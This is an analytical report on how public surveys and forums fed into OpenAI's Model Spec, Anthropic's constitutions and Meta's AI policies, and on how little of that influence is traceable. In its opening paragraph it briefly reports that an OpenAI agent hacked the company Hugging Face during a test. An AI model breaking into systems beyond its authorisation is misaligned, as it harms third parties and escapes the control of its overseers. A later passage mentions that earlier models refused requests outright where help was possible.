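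The survey had little to do with why OpenAI rewrote the guidelines in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* connects the rewrite with the scrutiny that followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI presented the new version as a way to help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations while people stay in control.

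In the rewrite, OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, which affects what the public could usefully be asked. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company argued that the way a model answers should depend on each user's language, culture and preferences, which it can learn from their comments and context. If every user gets their own style, there is no need to choose one by majority vote. Public input then matters mainly for what stays the same for everyone, such as the requirement that models treat questions objectively unless a user explicitly asks for a particular point of view.

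thezvi complains that many of the new examples in the rewrite have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI could draw harder examples from the contested prompts in its survey.

OpenAI does not seem to have held another survey of this kind. In February 2025 it said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future, and the August study was described as a first iteration. But Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements up to late November 2026, lists no further round. Hitzig and colleagues recruited some new participants for their 2026 follow-up, but OpenAI has not credited that study with any later edit.

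OpenAI invited anyone to comment on the October 2026 version. This costs little, but the people who comment on a long technical document are unlikely to resemble the public. Unlike a comment form, a survey of a varied pool of people can show how common an opinion is.

### Did the edits change how OpenAI's models behave?

No published test isolates the effect of the edits. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, and reported that its newer models complied better than older ones. OpenAI thinks most of the improvement is real, and that a small part comes from judging older models by rules written after they were trained. The scores are for whole sections, so they can't show whether editing one sentence made a difference.

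A more direct test would give models from before and after September 2025 the same few hundred requests for political speeches, half about named politicians and half about general issues. If refusals fell only for the named politicians, the edit would be a plausible cause. The result would still not be conclusive, because OpenAI changed its approach to refusals in the same revision and now trains models to give as much safe help as they can where they might previously have refused outright. Survey participants ranked answers from before that change, so part of what they disliked may have disappeared for other reasons.

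Some later changes resemble what participants wanted but have a different documented source. An OpenAI researcher inferred from the survey that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better, then extended the Model Spec's guidance to cover signs of delusion and mania. OpenAI credits mental health experts for the model update and does not mention the survey in its summary of the new guidance.

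Public consultation is one of several sources of ideas for OpenAI's Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from many departments approve the final text. The company says that many changes since 2024 came from public feedback, but it counts online forms, published criticism and organised consultations together, so the statement does not show how much the survey of a thousand people contributed.

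### One public principle in Claude 3

When Anthropic tested its public constitution in 2023, its commercial models followed a different document. Huang and colleagues wrote that October that Claude relied on a constitution "curated by Anthropic employees". Five months later, in its report on the training and testing of Claude 3 (the model card), Anthropic said it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, which it drew from the public constitution project, Collective Constitutional AI.

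One principle in the public's constitution favours the response that is most "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Anthropic's own constitution had no close equivalent. This is the best evidence that public input led to something a company would otherwise have missed, though Anthropic might have noticed the gap later through complaints or its own tests.

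No one has separately measured the principle's effect. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 showed less social bias than its earlier models on the BBQ test, but Claude 3 was a new generation with different training data and abilities. The 2023 experiment compared models that differed only in their constitutions, so the best evidence of an effect on behaviour comes from a model that Anthropic never released. For Claude 3, only the change in its rules is documented.

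About half of the ideas in the public constitution had no equivalent in Anthropic's, and the company has credited only one of them as a source for Claude's training. The difficulty of the training may partly explain this. Huang and colleagues found Constitutional AI more complicated than they had expected and doubted that they could have trained their models without close help from its developers. Adding one principle to a constitution that already works is also much less risky than replacing it.

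Anthropic's January 2026 constitution does not credit the public version. The company said it had sought comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. The document explains Anthropic's values at length instead of listing short principles, and it includes the protection of vulnerable groups among many considerations for Claude to weigh. It is unclear whether Anthropic dropped the disability principle or considers it covered by the broader wording.

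Under the new constitution, Claude should also be even-handed on political subjects, much as the American participants wanted in 2023. This resemblance is also weak evidence of public influence, because any company whose customers disagree about politics has a commercial reason to want the same thing. If Anthropic's dialogues with religious and cross-cultural groups began around the time the company announced them in May, they cannot have influenced the January text, though they could influence a later version.

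### Which findings do companies adopt?

No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced public input through a company's decisions to the behaviour of a released model. The closest is Petit and Oleart's account of the European Commission's panel on virtual worlds, where officials used recommendations mainly when they supported what the Commission already wanted. A similar study of an AI company would need early drafts, meeting records and training histories, which companies rarely share. The evidence in the table therefore comes mostly from what the companies have published, and is listed from strongest to weakest.

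| Case | Published change | Link to public input | Measured effect on behaviour | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research model, 2023 | None, as the model was not released | Trained on the public's principles | Less social bias than the comparison model | Probably not, though from one pair of models |
| Disability principle in Claude 3, 2024 | Yes | A particular principle | None reported separately | Perhaps not |
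| OpenAI's wording on political content, 2025 | Yes | A particular disagreement | None reported separately | Unclear |
| Meta's mute assist | Yes | The forum as a whole | None reported | Unclear |
| Meta's notices and memory controls | Features exist | General findings | None reported | Probably |
| Meta's neutral default and attention to vulnerable users | No product named | General findings | None reported | Unclear |
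| Meta's forums of 2024 and 2025 | None named | None claimed | None | – |

The changes to released products that companies link most clearly to public input were specific, easy to make, and consistent with existing company policies. Anthropic added one principle to a constitution that already opposed discrimination. OpenAI clarified a permission it had already given. Meta offered creators another moderation tool on a platform where it already wanted less harassment. None of these changes required the company to give up a product or accept a serious new risk.

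The three proposals that companies did not adopt would each have placed a large burden or risk on the company, more than the proposals that were adopted. A limit on romance would have restricted Meta's AI characters for adults. Not all three would have limited the companies' products, since the two that OpenAI turned down or deferred would have let its models do more. But allowing erotica required OpenAI to work out how to keep children away from it, and allowing tailored political content could have made the company a tool for manipulating voters.

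Simple counts of adopted proposals are misleading when the company had already planned some of them. Suppose a forum makes ten recommendations, seven of which the company had already planned, and the company carries out those seven and one of the other three. It can truthfully announce that it adopted 80 per cent of the recommendations, although the forum changed at most one decision. Counting only the recommendations the company had not already planned would give a fairer figure of one in three.

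The pattern rests on very few cases, and it may partly reflect what outsiders can see. A company that edits one sentence in a public document can easily name the source of the change. If a forum made Meta's designers more careful about privacy over several years, neither they nor anyone else could point to the moment it happened. Public input may therefore have large effects that leave no evidence.

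The effect of public input is also easier to check when a company publishes its rules. OpenAI releases successive versions of its Model Spec with a list of changes, so anyone can check whether a proposal from a survey appears in the next version. Anthropic published both constitutions from its experiment and named the principle it later used. The public learned about Meta's standards for romantic conversations only because Reuters obtained them. If Meta published those standards and their revisions, readers could compare them with the forum's results and see which proposals the company decided not to follow.
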